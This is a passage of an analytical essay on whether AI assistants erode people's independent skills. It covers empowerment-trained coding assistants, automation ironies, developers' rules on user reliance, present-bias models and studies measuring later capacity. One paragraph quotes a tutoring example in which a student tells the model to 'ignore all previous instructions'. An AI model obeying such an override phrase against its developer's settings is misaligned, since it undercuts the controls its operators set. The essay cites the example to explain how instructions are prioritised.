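In symbols, the method keeps the largest number of tokens i for which −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) is less than η, so their joint probability must be above a threshold of 2^(−η). Suppose the office worker's program is opening the sales file for the last branch, and the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. The token after those determines whether the program matches rows by product name or product number, and the model gives her actual choice a probability of 0.5. The running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45. Ellis and colleagues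 set η to 0.32 in their simulations, which makes the threshold about 0.80, so the assistant would finish opening the file and leave the matching to her.

Predictability is linked to empowerment because a person's next token cannot influence the rest of the program by more bits than there is uncertainty about the token. If her next token is easy to predict, she gives up almost no control by letting the assistant type it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her much control. For example, it may be hard to predict whether she will call a variable "total" or "sum", and the choice may make no difference to what the program does.

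### What the coding experiments measured

Eighteen people worked on a short Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no preference, at least that many would choose it by chance about 1.5% of the time. The Empower assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were roughly half as long. People accepted few suggestions from either assistant, 8.1% from Empower and 6.2% from the other.

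The version they tried was less restrained than the one in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, which lowered the threshold to 1/16. In the spreadsheet example, the assistant could continue past three fifty-fifty choices and would stop only at the fourth. The pilot participants' preferences therefore helped determine how many decisions the assistant left to its users.

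In the simulations, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower led to correct programs 17.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With a Llama-3.3-70B programmer and a Qwen3-8B assistant, the gap was much smaller, 21.8% to 19.8%, and could easily be chance. Ellis and colleagues didn't report how often the simulated programmer succeeded without any assistant, so the results show which assistants did better but not how much any of them helped.

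They also proposed a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A wrong program scores zero, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

Suppose a correct program needs 200 more tokens. The score is about 0.90 if the programmer writes them herself and about 0.98 if the assistant writes them and she only has to read them. That difference is reasonable if she wants a working program with little effort. But if she is learning, writing the code herself still lowers the score, even though she may need the practice.

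### More control and less skill

Because the calculation counts the assistant as part of the person's world, empowerment can rise while independent capacity falls. Suppose the office worker could make either of two reports by herself before she had an assistant, which is 1 bit of empowerment. With the assistant, she can ask for any of eight, which is 3 bits. After a year of using it, she has forgotten how to make the original two, and without it she can only resend last week's file. Her unaided empowerment has fallen from 1 bit to zero, but an evaluator who always measured her with the assistant present would still record 3 bits.

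Researchers could use the same mathematics to measure part of independent capacity by replacing π_R with an assistant that does nothing and letting the person act as she does after months of help. None of the three teams did this. Ellis and colleagues came closest, since their participants worked alone for 25 minutes, but that was before the participants used either assistant.

Effective empowerment can detect some kinds of dependence. A programmer who accepts every suggestion without looking has no influence on the program, and her score would fall towards zero. But someone who types a different request each time would still score highly, even if she could carry out none of them herself.

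Empower may also take away practice that a beginner needs. It uses a language model to determine which code is obvious, and a loop classed as obvious may be new to the trainee. The assistant would finish the loop for him and leave him to decide how to match the rows, which he might find difficult because he has never written a loop.

### When the assistant is missing or wrong

The main objection to judging the pair together is that people sometimes have to work without the assistant or correct it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) developed the argument that Ferdman recalls. It looked at industrial plants, where human operators took over from automatic controls when something went wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching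 the controls, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

Bainbridge was equally doubtful that people could supervise automation by watching it. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions.

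AI assistants add a commercial risk. A developer can raise the price, and a user who can't work without the assistant may have to pay it unless a competitor offers something similar.

Defenders of judging the pair together can reply that these risks justify backup skills only in some jobs. Bainbridge's own recommendations support this reply, because they vary with how quickly a process changes, how often it fails and what it costs to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, she recommends automatic shutdown. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, no operator can react in time, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response. Human skill matters most when there is time to act but the process cannot be stopped, as with an aircraft in flight. She suggests that operators in such cases control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

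Much office work can stop for a few hours with little harm. The man with the letter from his landlord can usually wait until the evening for a translation, and the office worker's report may be just as useful at four o'clock as at ten. Doctors who read scans are in a different position. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy, which found that unaided detection was lower after routine exposure to AI. Someone who favors judging the person and the assistant together could still require doctors and pilots to keep their skills, without requiring the same of everyone who uses a spreadsheet.

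This reply works better for outages than for errors, because people can stop and wait only if they know something is wrong. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and warned that they can hide a developing fault until it is beyond control. An assistant that won't load has failed obviously, but if it matches umbrellas to raincoats, nothing alerts the user and the report still goes out at ten with the error in it.

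The people who keep the backup skills also need a way to learn them. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. An office that wants one person able to repair its scripts faces this problem when the senior analyst retires. It would have to let a trainee write scripts himself for months or years, even though the work would go faster if the assistant wrote them. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training people to intervene.

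## The case for leaving the choice to the user

A trainee may not want to spend months writing scripts by hand so that his office has someone who can repair them. Some people think the decision should start with what he wants. On this view, later capacity counts when, and because, the user wants or needs it. In the formula A + wC, each user sets her own w, the weight on later capacity.

### Asking for a letter

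Suppose the man who had his landlord's letter translated now wants to reply with a complaint that his boiler has been broken for nine days, and he asks an assistant to write it in the landlord's language. The assistant could write it, or it could help him write it himself and correct his mistakes, which would teach him more of the language. But he asked for a letter, and an assistant that gave him a lesson instead would be overriding his decision for his own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

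He probably knows better than the assistant whether the lesson is worth having. He knows how tired he is, whether he plans to stay in the country and whether his daughter will write the next letter. An assistant that remembered years of conversations might know these things too, but many defenders of autonomy would still object to it choosing for him. They think a competent adult may decide such matters for himself, even if he decides badly.

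This is an argument against withholding help, and the assistant can still offer to teach. It can write the letter and add that it will explain the grammar if the user likes, which adds only one line for him to read. Quietly giving him a worse letter so that he has to work on it would be harder to defend than openly refusing, because he would not know to look for help elsewhere.

A developer who stops an assistant from writing people's letters makes that decision for everyone who uses the product, many of whom may have built their work around it. A friend who declines to write someone's letters arguably doesn't violate anyone's autonomy, but the friend decides for only one person.

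### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its model Claude not to encourage people to lean on it too heavily when that doesn't really serve them. It accepts the kinds of reliance that the user "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the case differently if the user has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

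OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) puts more weight on what the user asks for. OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy. When a user asks for code without saying whether they want an explanation, the spec treats the choice to include one as a default that users and developers can change. Models should assume that people have a "weak preference towards self-actualization", but this assumption must never override an instruction. A model may politely object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but should then respect the user's final decision.

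OpenAI also has a rule about dependence that neither users nor developers can switch off. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the rule discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The rule does not address the loss of skills, such as the ability to write a script. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. Its summaries of those updates mention teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, but no change to the rules on autonomy.

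The man would get his letter under both companies' rules. The results could differ for someone who writes at the start of a conversation that she wants to learn, then asks for the answer twenty minutes later. Anthropic counts her earlier wish as a reason to treat the request differently, though it doesn't tell Claude what to do if she insists. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later message normally replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it, so she would probably get the answer.

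These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it, and OpenAI makes a similar admission about its models.

### Three requests

Anthropic's test is hard to apply because it depends on what a user would think on reflection, and an assistant usually sees only what the user typed.

A manager asks for a spreadsheet formula that finds each customer's most recent order. She needs one twice a year, can check the result against a few customers she knows, and doesn't want a lesson. She would almost certainly endorse relying on the assistant. If she had instead asked for forty such formulas since January, she might approve of each request and still be unhappy to learn that she now asks for help with nearly everything she does in a spreadsheet. Ferdman's worry about small losses applies here, and Anthropic doesn't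 specify whether the person should reflect on one request or on her habits. An assistant that remembers the earlier requests could mention them and offer a ten-minute explanation.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old student pastes in an algebra problem that OpenAI uses as an example. She has to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. If she wants to pass an exam in June, she would probably agree on reflection that copying the answer won't help. But she may sincerely think algebra is a waste of her time, even after a long and careful conversation about it. In that case the test, taken literally, allows the assistant to give her the answer.

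Most teachers would resist that conclusion, and they could say she hasn't reflected properly, because at fifteen she can't know what she will want at twenty-five. They may well be right, but if reflection counts as proper only when it leads her to value algebra, the test no longer depends on what she thinks. Her judgment at twenty-five would also be unreliable, since people often come to approve of whatever path they took. Anthropic has an extra difficulty because it requires users of its own Claude app to be adults and tells Claude to avoid unfounded guesses about age. A message containing an algebra problem could come from the student or from her father.

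The hardest of the three requests comes from a trainee doctor, who asks for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) for a patient with chest pain. This patient needs the best list available tonight, but her future patients need her to notice when a list leaves out a blood clot in the lung. She might endorse relying on the assistant because she expects always to have one. The test requires only her endorsement, even though other people bear much of the risk.

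She may also be unable to reflect on the most important fact, whether the assistant is teaching her something false. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students practised with a simulated AI that was systematically wrong about one type of case. The students repeated its mistake when they later worked without it. A trainee can't decide whether she minds picking up an error if she doesn't know she has picked one up.

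If the patient is stable, the trainee could write her own list before seeing the assistant's. That takes a few minutes and gives her practice and a check. In an emergency the assistant should answer at once and leave any teaching for later. But this solution comes from considering the patient and the hospital as well as what the trainee would endorse.

### Wanting to learn and taking the answer

The office worker who means to learn on Friday and asks for the finished script on Monday may have what economists call present bias. In the standard model, a person counts costs and benefits that arrive now in full, and multiplies everything later by a number b below 1:

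value = what happens now + b × what happens later

Suppose learning the matching step takes her 55 extra minutes on Monday and will save her 90 minutes over the following months, and that b is 0.5. On Friday both the extra time and the saving are in the future, so learning is worth 0.5 × (90 − 55), or 17.5 minutes, and she plans to do it. On Monday the 55 minutes are immediate and count in full, so learning is worth −55 + 0.5 × 90, or −10 minutes, and she takes the script. The next Friday she makes the same plan again, and she could repeat this for years while sincerely wanting to learn.

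Her Monday request may be as considered as her Friday wish, because on Monday she knows things that she didn't know on Friday. Perhaps a client has moved the deadline to ten o'clock, and finishing the report is now more important. A single request doesn't show whether she had a good reason or lapsed. Better evidence of a lapse would be that she also takes the script on quiet Mondays and regrets it afterwards.

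### How an unused assistant can change what people learn

People who favour leaving the choice to the user can usually say that nobody has to use an assistant. The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2026) give a reason to doubt that this settles the matter. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, they model a junior researcher who can resist an immediate reward but finds resisting unpleasant. Adding a tempting option can therefore make her worse off even when she turns it down, which is how they distinguish her problem from present bias.

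In each period the researcher chooses a quick project or a long one. The quick project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. The long one pays more, but only in the next period, and G is what that later payment is worth to her now. If she is skilled, she always succeeds. If she is unskilled, she succeeds with probability p_N working alone and with a higher probability, p_A, using AI. Working alone lets her become skilled by the next period, while using AI leaves her unskilled. Resisting temptation costs her

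α × (the best immediate payoff available − the immediate payoff of her choice)²

α measures how hard she finds it to resist AI. If α is zero, AI can't make her worse off, since she can ignore it without effort. She might still use it for long projects and never learn, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off". Suppose G is 4, p_N is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9. Using AI is worth 3.6 in every period, while working alone is worth 2 in the first period and 4 after that. She will use AI if she values the next period at less than 80% of the current one. Someone who leaves the choice to users has little reason to object, because she gets what she prefers.

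With α at 3.6, the same researcher's payoffs in each period are as follows.

| Her situation | Quick project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI available | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Unskilled, AI available, works alone | −0.08 | −0.92 |
| Unskilled, uses AI | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Skilled, works alone | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Before AI arrives, she does best by staying unskilled and working on long projects, which gives her 1.10. If she became skilled, quick projects would be certain to succeed, and this would make them so tempting that resisting them would use up most of the gain from a long project. She would therefore do quick projects and get 1.00.

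When AI becomes available, an unskilled researcher can get 0.90 immediately by using it on a quick project. Doing the long project alone now means resisting a temptation worth 0.90 instead of 0.50, which reduces her payoff by about 2.92 instead of 0.90. The best she can do while unskilled falls from 1.10 to 0.90, which is less than the 1.00 she could get with skill. AI therefore gives her a reason to become skilled, and she will accept one bad period of working alone to do so if she values the next period at more than about 91% of the current one.

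Fudenberg and Levine call this effect "encouragement", and it leaves the researcher worse off, with 1.00 instead of 1.10. A less patient researcher gives up long projects and does quick ones with AI, which they call "discouragement". The patient researcher also gives up long projects, even for the one period in which she works alone. This "reversal" depends on the square in the formula. If resisting made her worse off in proportion to the temptation, a new option would make all the others worse by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

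The model is theoretical, and the numbers in this example don't come from data. It treats all AI help alike, so it can't represent a tutor that gives hints. It also assumes that skilled researchers do better without AI, which would be false if an assistant outperformed experts. In a more general version, Fudenberg and Levine let AI users learn too. They give an example in which working alone always produces skill but succeeds only 10% of the time, while AI succeeds 90% of the time and its users still have a 99% chance of becoming skilled. The researcher in that example should use the AI, however patient she is. The case for resisting help therefore depends on how much less people learn with AI than they would alone.

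### Locks, study modes and boosts

With a commitment setting, the office worker could tell the assistant on Friday to refuse any request for a finished script until the end of the month. An ordinary message may not be enough, because under OpenAI's rules her request on Monday would normally replace it. An instruction from the company that built the product takes priority over hers. In OpenAI's example with the garden problem, a developer has told the model to act as a tutor and give only hints. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should respond with another hint. For the office worker's restriction to still apply on Monday, it would therefore have to be built into the product.

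Locks are most useful to people who can predict their own lapses, and they cause problems when something unexpected happens. If the client moves the deadline, the office worker will want her script. A lock that took a day to cancel would stop her from acting on an impulse on Monday morning but still let her cancel in time for a deadline she could see coming.

For Fudenberg and Levine's researcher, a lock would restore the payoff of 1.10 by removing the temptation. It would also leave her unskilled, because AI was her reason to learn. A setting can therefore make someone better off by her own standards without improving what she can do alone.

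Study modes are a gentler approach in which the assistant responds with hints and questions, and the user can usually switch them off. They help someone who would like hints but forgets to ask for them, but they help less when the user is tempted to switch the mode off and get the finished script.

People also want different kinds of help at different stages of a job. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) first compared the feedback that human experts and ChatGPT gave 12 people on charts they had designed. The experts gave supporting help, such as hints and principles, 32 times, and ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT mostly demonstrated solutions, 73 times to the experts' 23. Ahn and colleagues then instructed a chatbot to behave more like the experts, and 24 people tried both it and an ordinary chatbot on their own charts. People who were still exploring or developing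 a design strongly preferred the expert-like chatbot, though it took more mental effort. Some who were evaluating a design preferred direct answers. The surveys, interviews and chat logs show what people liked, not what they could later do alone, but they suggest that a single setting for each user would be too crude.

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes two ways of improving people's decisions. A nudge steers people towards a choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise, whereas a boost strengthens their own ability to decide. An intervention was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour once it is removed, and more likely a boost if the change lasts.

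A study mode that is on by default is a nudge. The office worker may work through hints for a year, then go back to getting finished scripts when the company changes the default. Teaching her to try each problem for ten minutes before asking, or to estimate how often she will need a skill, would be a boost, and she could use it with any assistant. Boosts fit this position well because they need the person's cooperation, so a developer can't easily impose them. That need for cooperation also makes them weakest for people with strong present bias, who can put off learning the ten-minute rule as easily as the matching step. A lock could help those people more, if they choose it themselves.

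### Capacities a role requires

None of these remedies helps much when a user doesn't want a skill that other people need her to have. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues approached this problem in October 2026 by proposing "governable dependence", meaning dependence that others can observe, that suits the person's role, and that lets her keep or develop the abilities the role still requires. They aim for a suitable distribution of abilities across people and AI systems rather than maximum independence for people.

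The abilities they have in mind include interpreting a system's output, disputing it, supervising the system, recovering when it fails and taking responsibility for the result. Someone can remain officially in charge of a system long after losing these abilities. A hospital might therefore let its doctors dictate all their letters to an assistant, but require trainees to write their own differential diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. It would also have to check from time to time that trainees can do this on their own, because otherwise it could not detect and manage their dependence on the assistant.

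This resembles the weak version of judging help by later capacity, with a different minimum for each role. The manager has to notice when a total looks wrong but doesn't have to write the formula, while the doctor's minimum is much higher. Because the idea concerns how skills are distributed among people, an office could also decide that only two of its twenty employees must be able to repair scripts.

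The idea works less well for the student. She is preparing for roles she hasn't chosen yet, so nobody can list the abilities they require. Employers can also change what a role requires. A firm that wants to save on training could require its analysts only to forward the assistant's reports, and they would then meet the requirements of their role even if they couldn't find an error in a report. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues leave open which abilities people should keep, so someone else has to decide.

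### Who decides

The man with the letter should clearly be the one to choose, because the evening and the letter are his, and he bears most of the consequences if he never learns the language. The case for letting users decide weakens as more of the consequences fall on other people, as they do with the doctor.

Employers have a claim to decide because they pay for the time and answer for the work. But a skill that an analyst can take to another firm is worth less to her employer than to her, so a firm left to itself may give her too little practice. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, under which beginners would work without AI before being allowed to use it. In their own model, this could fail an employer who wanted skilled staff, because keeping AI from the researcher in the example above would make her happier but leave her unskilled. The same rule would build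 the skill in a researcher who would otherwise let AI do her long projects and never learn, though against her wishes.

Schools have a stronger claim to make this choice for the user, since their purpose is to develop abilities that pupils may not value yet. A school can set up an assistant as a tutor that withholds answers even from a pupil who demands them. But the school can't control the assistant on her phone, so it still has to persuade her or test her without access to either assistant. University students are adults, but they have enrolled in a course with requirements. A student who dislikes those requirements can argue against them or leave, and she has less reason to complain if the university's own assistant won't write her essay.

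Developers know least about any particular user's job or plans, and they may earn more from people who keep coming back. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue as a goal, but a user who can't work without an assistant may keep paying for it even if the model never tries to sell her anything. OpenAI also gives the companies that build on its models broad freedom to restrict what users can do, expecting those that restrict too much to lose users to competitors. If pupils choose their own tutoring app, one that withholds answers may lose many of them to one that provides them.

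Developers already make some choices for users based on age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs. OpenAI's summary of these principles lists risks such as self-harm, violent roleplay, dangerous activities and substance misuse. The list does not include homework, but a developer could use the same reasoning to give a fifteen-year-old hints by default and let her parents or school change the setting.

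Developers can't leave the decision to everyone else, because most users don't say whether they want to learn and the assistant has to do something. It could deliver the finished script with two sentences on how the matching works and an offer to explain more. The manager would lose a few seconds. The office worker on a quiet Monday might accept the offer, but the student could copy the answer and skip the explanation.

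## How later capacity can be measured

To find out whether the explanation was any use, someone has to test the office worker and the student later, without the assistant, and compare them with similar people who had another kind of help.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build that comparison into their definition. With the notation slightly shortened, the later-capacity effect is

ΔX(Γ, Γᶜ; τ) = X_τ(Γ) − X_τ(Γᶜ)

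- Γ (gamma) is a history of help. It covers every session in order, including the AI system, the way it gave help, the task and the time between sessions.
- Γᶜ is the comparison history, such as practising alone, reading a textbook or using a different assistant.
- τ (tau) is the horizon, the time between the end of the help and the test.
- X_τ(Γ) is the person's state at that time if she has had history Γ, and X_τ(Γᶜ) is her state if she has had the comparison history instead.
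- Δ (delta) marks the difference between the two.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that X can include skill, judgement, readiness to rely on AI, motivation, acquired biases and practical control, and they expect researchers to choose the ones that matter for a given role. Independent capacity covers skill and the part of motivation that keeps someone trying.

Nobody can observe both terms for one person, because the office worker either received the finished script on the first Monday or she didn't. Researchers therefore compare the averages of two groups. They can't observe X directly either, only a test score that also depends on luck and test conditions. If one group took the test in a noisy room, the effect of the noise on their scores would look like an effect of the help.

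### Two assistants and a group without one

In a hypothetical study, three similar groups practise the same kind of task, one with assistant A, one with assistant B and one alone. A week later, everyone takes a test without help.

| Group | Score with help | Score alone a week later | Withdrawal gap | Later-capacity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 55% | 35 points | −10 points |
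| Assistant B | 75% | 70% | 5 points | +5 points |
| No assistant | – | 65% | – | – |

A's users scored 90% with the assistant and 55% without it, a withdrawal gap of 35 points. People who had practised alone scored 65% on the later test, so using A lowered later scores by only 10 points. The other 25 points are how much better A's users did with its help than people who had practised alone did on the later test. B's users scored 5 points lower without B than with it, but still scored 5 points higher than people who had practised alone.

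A small gap between users' scores with an assistant and their scores alone isn't a sign of good teaching. If B's developer made it so unhelpful that its users scored only 70% with it and still scored 70% alone, the gap would fall to zero even though nobody had learned more. A third assistant whose users scored 98% with it and 72% alone would have a better later-capacity effect than B, despite a gap of 26 points, about five times B's original gap.

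A's later-capacity effect of −10 could mean either that A slowed its users' learning or that they lost skill. If everyone scored 50% before the experiment, A's users improved by 5 points while the people who practised alone improved by 15. If everyone started at 65%, A's users got worse by 10 points while the others stayed the same. Only a test before the help began could distinguish the two cases.

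Assistant A's users score 15 points higher than assistant B's with help and 15 points lower without it. A developer who uses the formula A + wC should therefore prefer assistant B only if w, the weight on performance without help, is above 1.

### Fluent dependence

The withdrawal gap can help identify "fluent dependence", where work done with AI meets the standard but the person hasn't developed the ability it appears to demonstrate. Anderson and Zaza coined the term in a 2026 paper, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss. A teacher who reads a clear essay would normally conclude that the pupil can write clearly, but that conclusion is wrong if the clarity came from an assistant and the pupil can't write as clearly alone.

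Anderson and Zaza propose paired tasks as a check. The pupil writes one essay with AI and a comparable one without it, and the difference between the marks measures how far the first overstates what she can do alone. For a fair comparison, the teacher would need two topics of similar difficulty and would need to have half the class write the unaided essay first, because the effects of tiredness or practice could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

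Comparing a person's work with and without the assistant may be enough for a teacher or a recruiter, who wants to know what the person can do now, not what she might have been able to do with different help. But a pupil could show an enormous gap between the two on her first day with an assistant, before it has had time to affect what she can do alone.

Unaided tests can also mislead. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) considers the English tests that universities use to judge whether applicants are ready to study in English, which measure what an applicant can do alone. Gui argues that the scores remain meaningful, but that what they predict is less clear when students will read and write with generative AI. A university that expects its students to use an assistant might learn more by testing applicants with one and checking whether they notice when it misrepresents a source.

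### Choices that change the answer

Researchers who agree on the definition still have to choose a comparison group, a test and when to give it. Assistant B's effect is +5 compared with practising alone and +15 compared with assistant A, and it might be negative compared with a good human tutor. These would all be correct, because each uses a different comparison group. "No help" could mean practising the same problems alone or not practising at all, and almost any lesson would produce better results than not practising.

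The delay before a test affects what else the score reflects. Scores on an immediate test can reflect tiredness, irritation at losing the assistant, and answers people remember from ten minutes earlier. Scores on a test two months later reflect forgetting and whatever people did in the meantime, which may include using another assistant. In the experiment on the volumes of solids, a researcher who stopped measuring at the end of practice would have recommended the wrong schedule.

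The results also depend on how closely the test resembles the practice. A student who copied the dimensions of the garden with an area of 40 square metres can write "5 by 8" again next week without understanding anything. Changing the area to 54 tests a small transfer, because she needs the method to get the answer, 6 by 9. A much larger transfer, such as designing a garden with the greatest area for a given length of fence, might be too hard for everybody and hide a real difference between the groups.

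Even a test on new problems can give a misleading result if every problem has the same answer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which medical students practised a simulated diagnosis with different kinds of AI support and then worked alone. On 30 cases that depended on a sign nobody had told them about, students who had received feedback after every practice case got 56% right, while students who had received only the AI's advice got 48%. On 40 cases with familiar signs, the feedback group did slightly worse, at 74% against 78%, and over all 70 cases the two groups were about level. The correct answer to all 30 hidden-sign cases was "positive", so the feedback group may have scored higher on them because it had learned the sign, or only because it had become more willing to call a patient ill. Including healthy patients who resembled the hidden-sign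 cases would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

People behave differently if they know they will be tested without the assistant. A trainee who expects the test may take notes, ask for explanations and practise beforehand. A surprise test better shows what he can do alone after ordinary use, though his score may also reflect his annoyance. The announced test is more relevant to a student preparing for an exam, and the surprise test to a doctor whose software fails during a shift.

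A single accuracy score also combines lack of skill with giving up, because researchers usually count a skipped question as wrong. Someone who tries all ten questions and gets four wrong scores 60%, as does someone who solves six and gives up on the rest. The first person needs to learn something, while the second may only need to keep going. Recording skips and the time spent on each question takes almost no extra work.

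The hardest choice may be whether to give both groups the same number of practice problems or the same amount of time. If both groups do twelve problems, the people with an assistant will probably finish sooner and spend less time thinking. If both groups get thirty minutes, the assisted group may see twice as many problems. The first design measures the effect of the help per problem, and the second measures it per hour. Neither counts the 55 minutes that the office worker saves and could spend learning something more useful to her.

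### An AI that was wrong about one kind of case

Sometimes a single score is not enough, even from a well-chosen test. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each containing 2,500 cells in two colours. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive under one version of the diagnostic rule and negative under the other. The researchers randomly assigned 43 of the students to see an AI's verdict above each picture.

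The simulated AI was right about 50 of the 60 practice cases. It was always wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. The researchers kept these out of the first ten cases so that students wouldn't distrust the AI from the start. They never told either group whether an answer was right. Immediately after the practice, both groups classified 25 new pictures alone.

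| Unaided test | Previously had AI advice | Never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the kind of case the AI got wrong | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other cases with a correct answer | 0% | 2% |
| Chose the AI's mistaken category for evenly split samples | 76% | 39% |

The task was easy, as the control group's scores show, and students could have ignored the AI and relied on what they saw. Instead, many adopted its mistake and applied it to the evenly split samples, which they had not seen during practice. They did very slightly better than the control group on everything else.

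If these results were averaged, the conclusion would depend on the mix of cases. A quarter of the test cases with a correct answer were of the affected kind, which gives an overall error rate of about 6.5% for the students who had used the AI and just under 2% for the others. If only 2% of the cases had been of that kind, the same error rates on each kind of case would give about 0.5% for the AI group and 2% for the control group, and the AI would appear to have helped students learn. The AI group does better overall when affected cases make up less than roughly 7% of the test. A hospital's trainees could therefore improve on average while learning to miss one particular illness.

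Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use this experiment to argue for reporting several outcomes, but they are careful about what it proves. The published significance tests treat each answer as independent, although every student gave many, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the small difference on the other cases. One change could also have produced both results, since a student who came to treat 40% dark cells as enough for a positive diagnosis would be wrong about the 40/60 samples and surer about the clearly positive ones.

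The larger finding is better supported, because Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found the same carry-over in three earlier experiments, one in a laboratory and two online. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much of the bias people took on, so the damage may be partly preventable. The students gave little sign that anything was wrong. Vicente and colleagues found that those who made the AI's mistake most often when working alone also tended to rate the AI as more helpful (the rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

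### When the comparison group changes too

Following people for longer brings a different difficulty, because the comparison group also changes over time. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 adults who believed at least one popular falsehood about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Participants rated how true each of 16 statements was from 0 to 100, and the researchers targeted the one each person believed most strongly.

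A third of them discussed that belief with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave them evidence against it over three rounds. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the subject, of a length meant to take about as long as the conversation. The rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. These are the average ratings of the people who answered every survey:

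| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the belief | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The study measured belief rather than skill, and people don't need practice to stop believing something. But it covers a longer period than most experiments on AI help, and it shows what can happen over that time.

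Using the answers of all 375 people and adjusting for their starting beliefs, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated that the corrective conversation had a 36.6-point advantage over the unrelated one straight afterwards, and a 20.8-point advantage after two months. The natural reading is that the lesson wore off by almost 16 points. Their definition allows a check, because a change in the effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

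6.0 − (−9.8) = 15.8

Belief rose by 6.0 points among people who had discussed their misconception and fell by 9.8 points in the comparison group, who had talked about cats and dogs. The comparison group's fall accounts for about 62% of the lost advantage.

Some of that fall may be regression to the mean. Each person's highest rating is likely to be slightly inflated by chance, so the same statement would tend to get a lower rating the next time even if nobody had changed their mind. The 62% is also uncertain because the groups lost people at different rates. By the two-month survey, 20% of the unrelated-conversation group had dropped out, compared with 12% of the corrective-conversation group and 8% of the textbook readers. If those who dropped out still held their beliefs firmly, the comparison group's ratings fell by less than it seems. Under various assumptions about the missing people,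 Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues got shares between 39% and 64%.

A researcher who had measured the comparison group only once, straight after the conversations, would have compared its score of 85 with the other group's score of 57 at two months and reported an effect of 28 points. The right comparison is with the comparison group's own score at two months, which was 75, and this gives an effect of 18 points.

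Corbett and Tangen concluded that the AI conversation and the textbook had converged by two months, because the difference was no longer statistically reliable. In the reanalysis, the AI's advantage over the textbook fell from 9.8 points to 8.2, a change of 1.6 points with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 8.2. The data are therefore no evidence of convergence, nor are they good evidence that the advantage held steady. Both results concern a fairly gentle textbook, whose passages gave accurate information on the subject without naming and refuting the myth.

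Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues would conclude that a skill was preserved only if researchers justify a margin for differences too small to matter and then show that the result lies within it. A developer who sets a floor of −2 points for the effect on later capacity would need an interval estimate entirely above −2. Showing this usually takes far more participants than detecting a large effect.

The conversations also barely changed average belief in the other 15 statements, and the three groups did not differ reliably. These participants didn't extend a correction from one myth to others, whereas the medical students repeated the AI's mistake on samples they hadn't seen before. A researcher who tests only the practised material would miss both results.

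### Measuring it in a product

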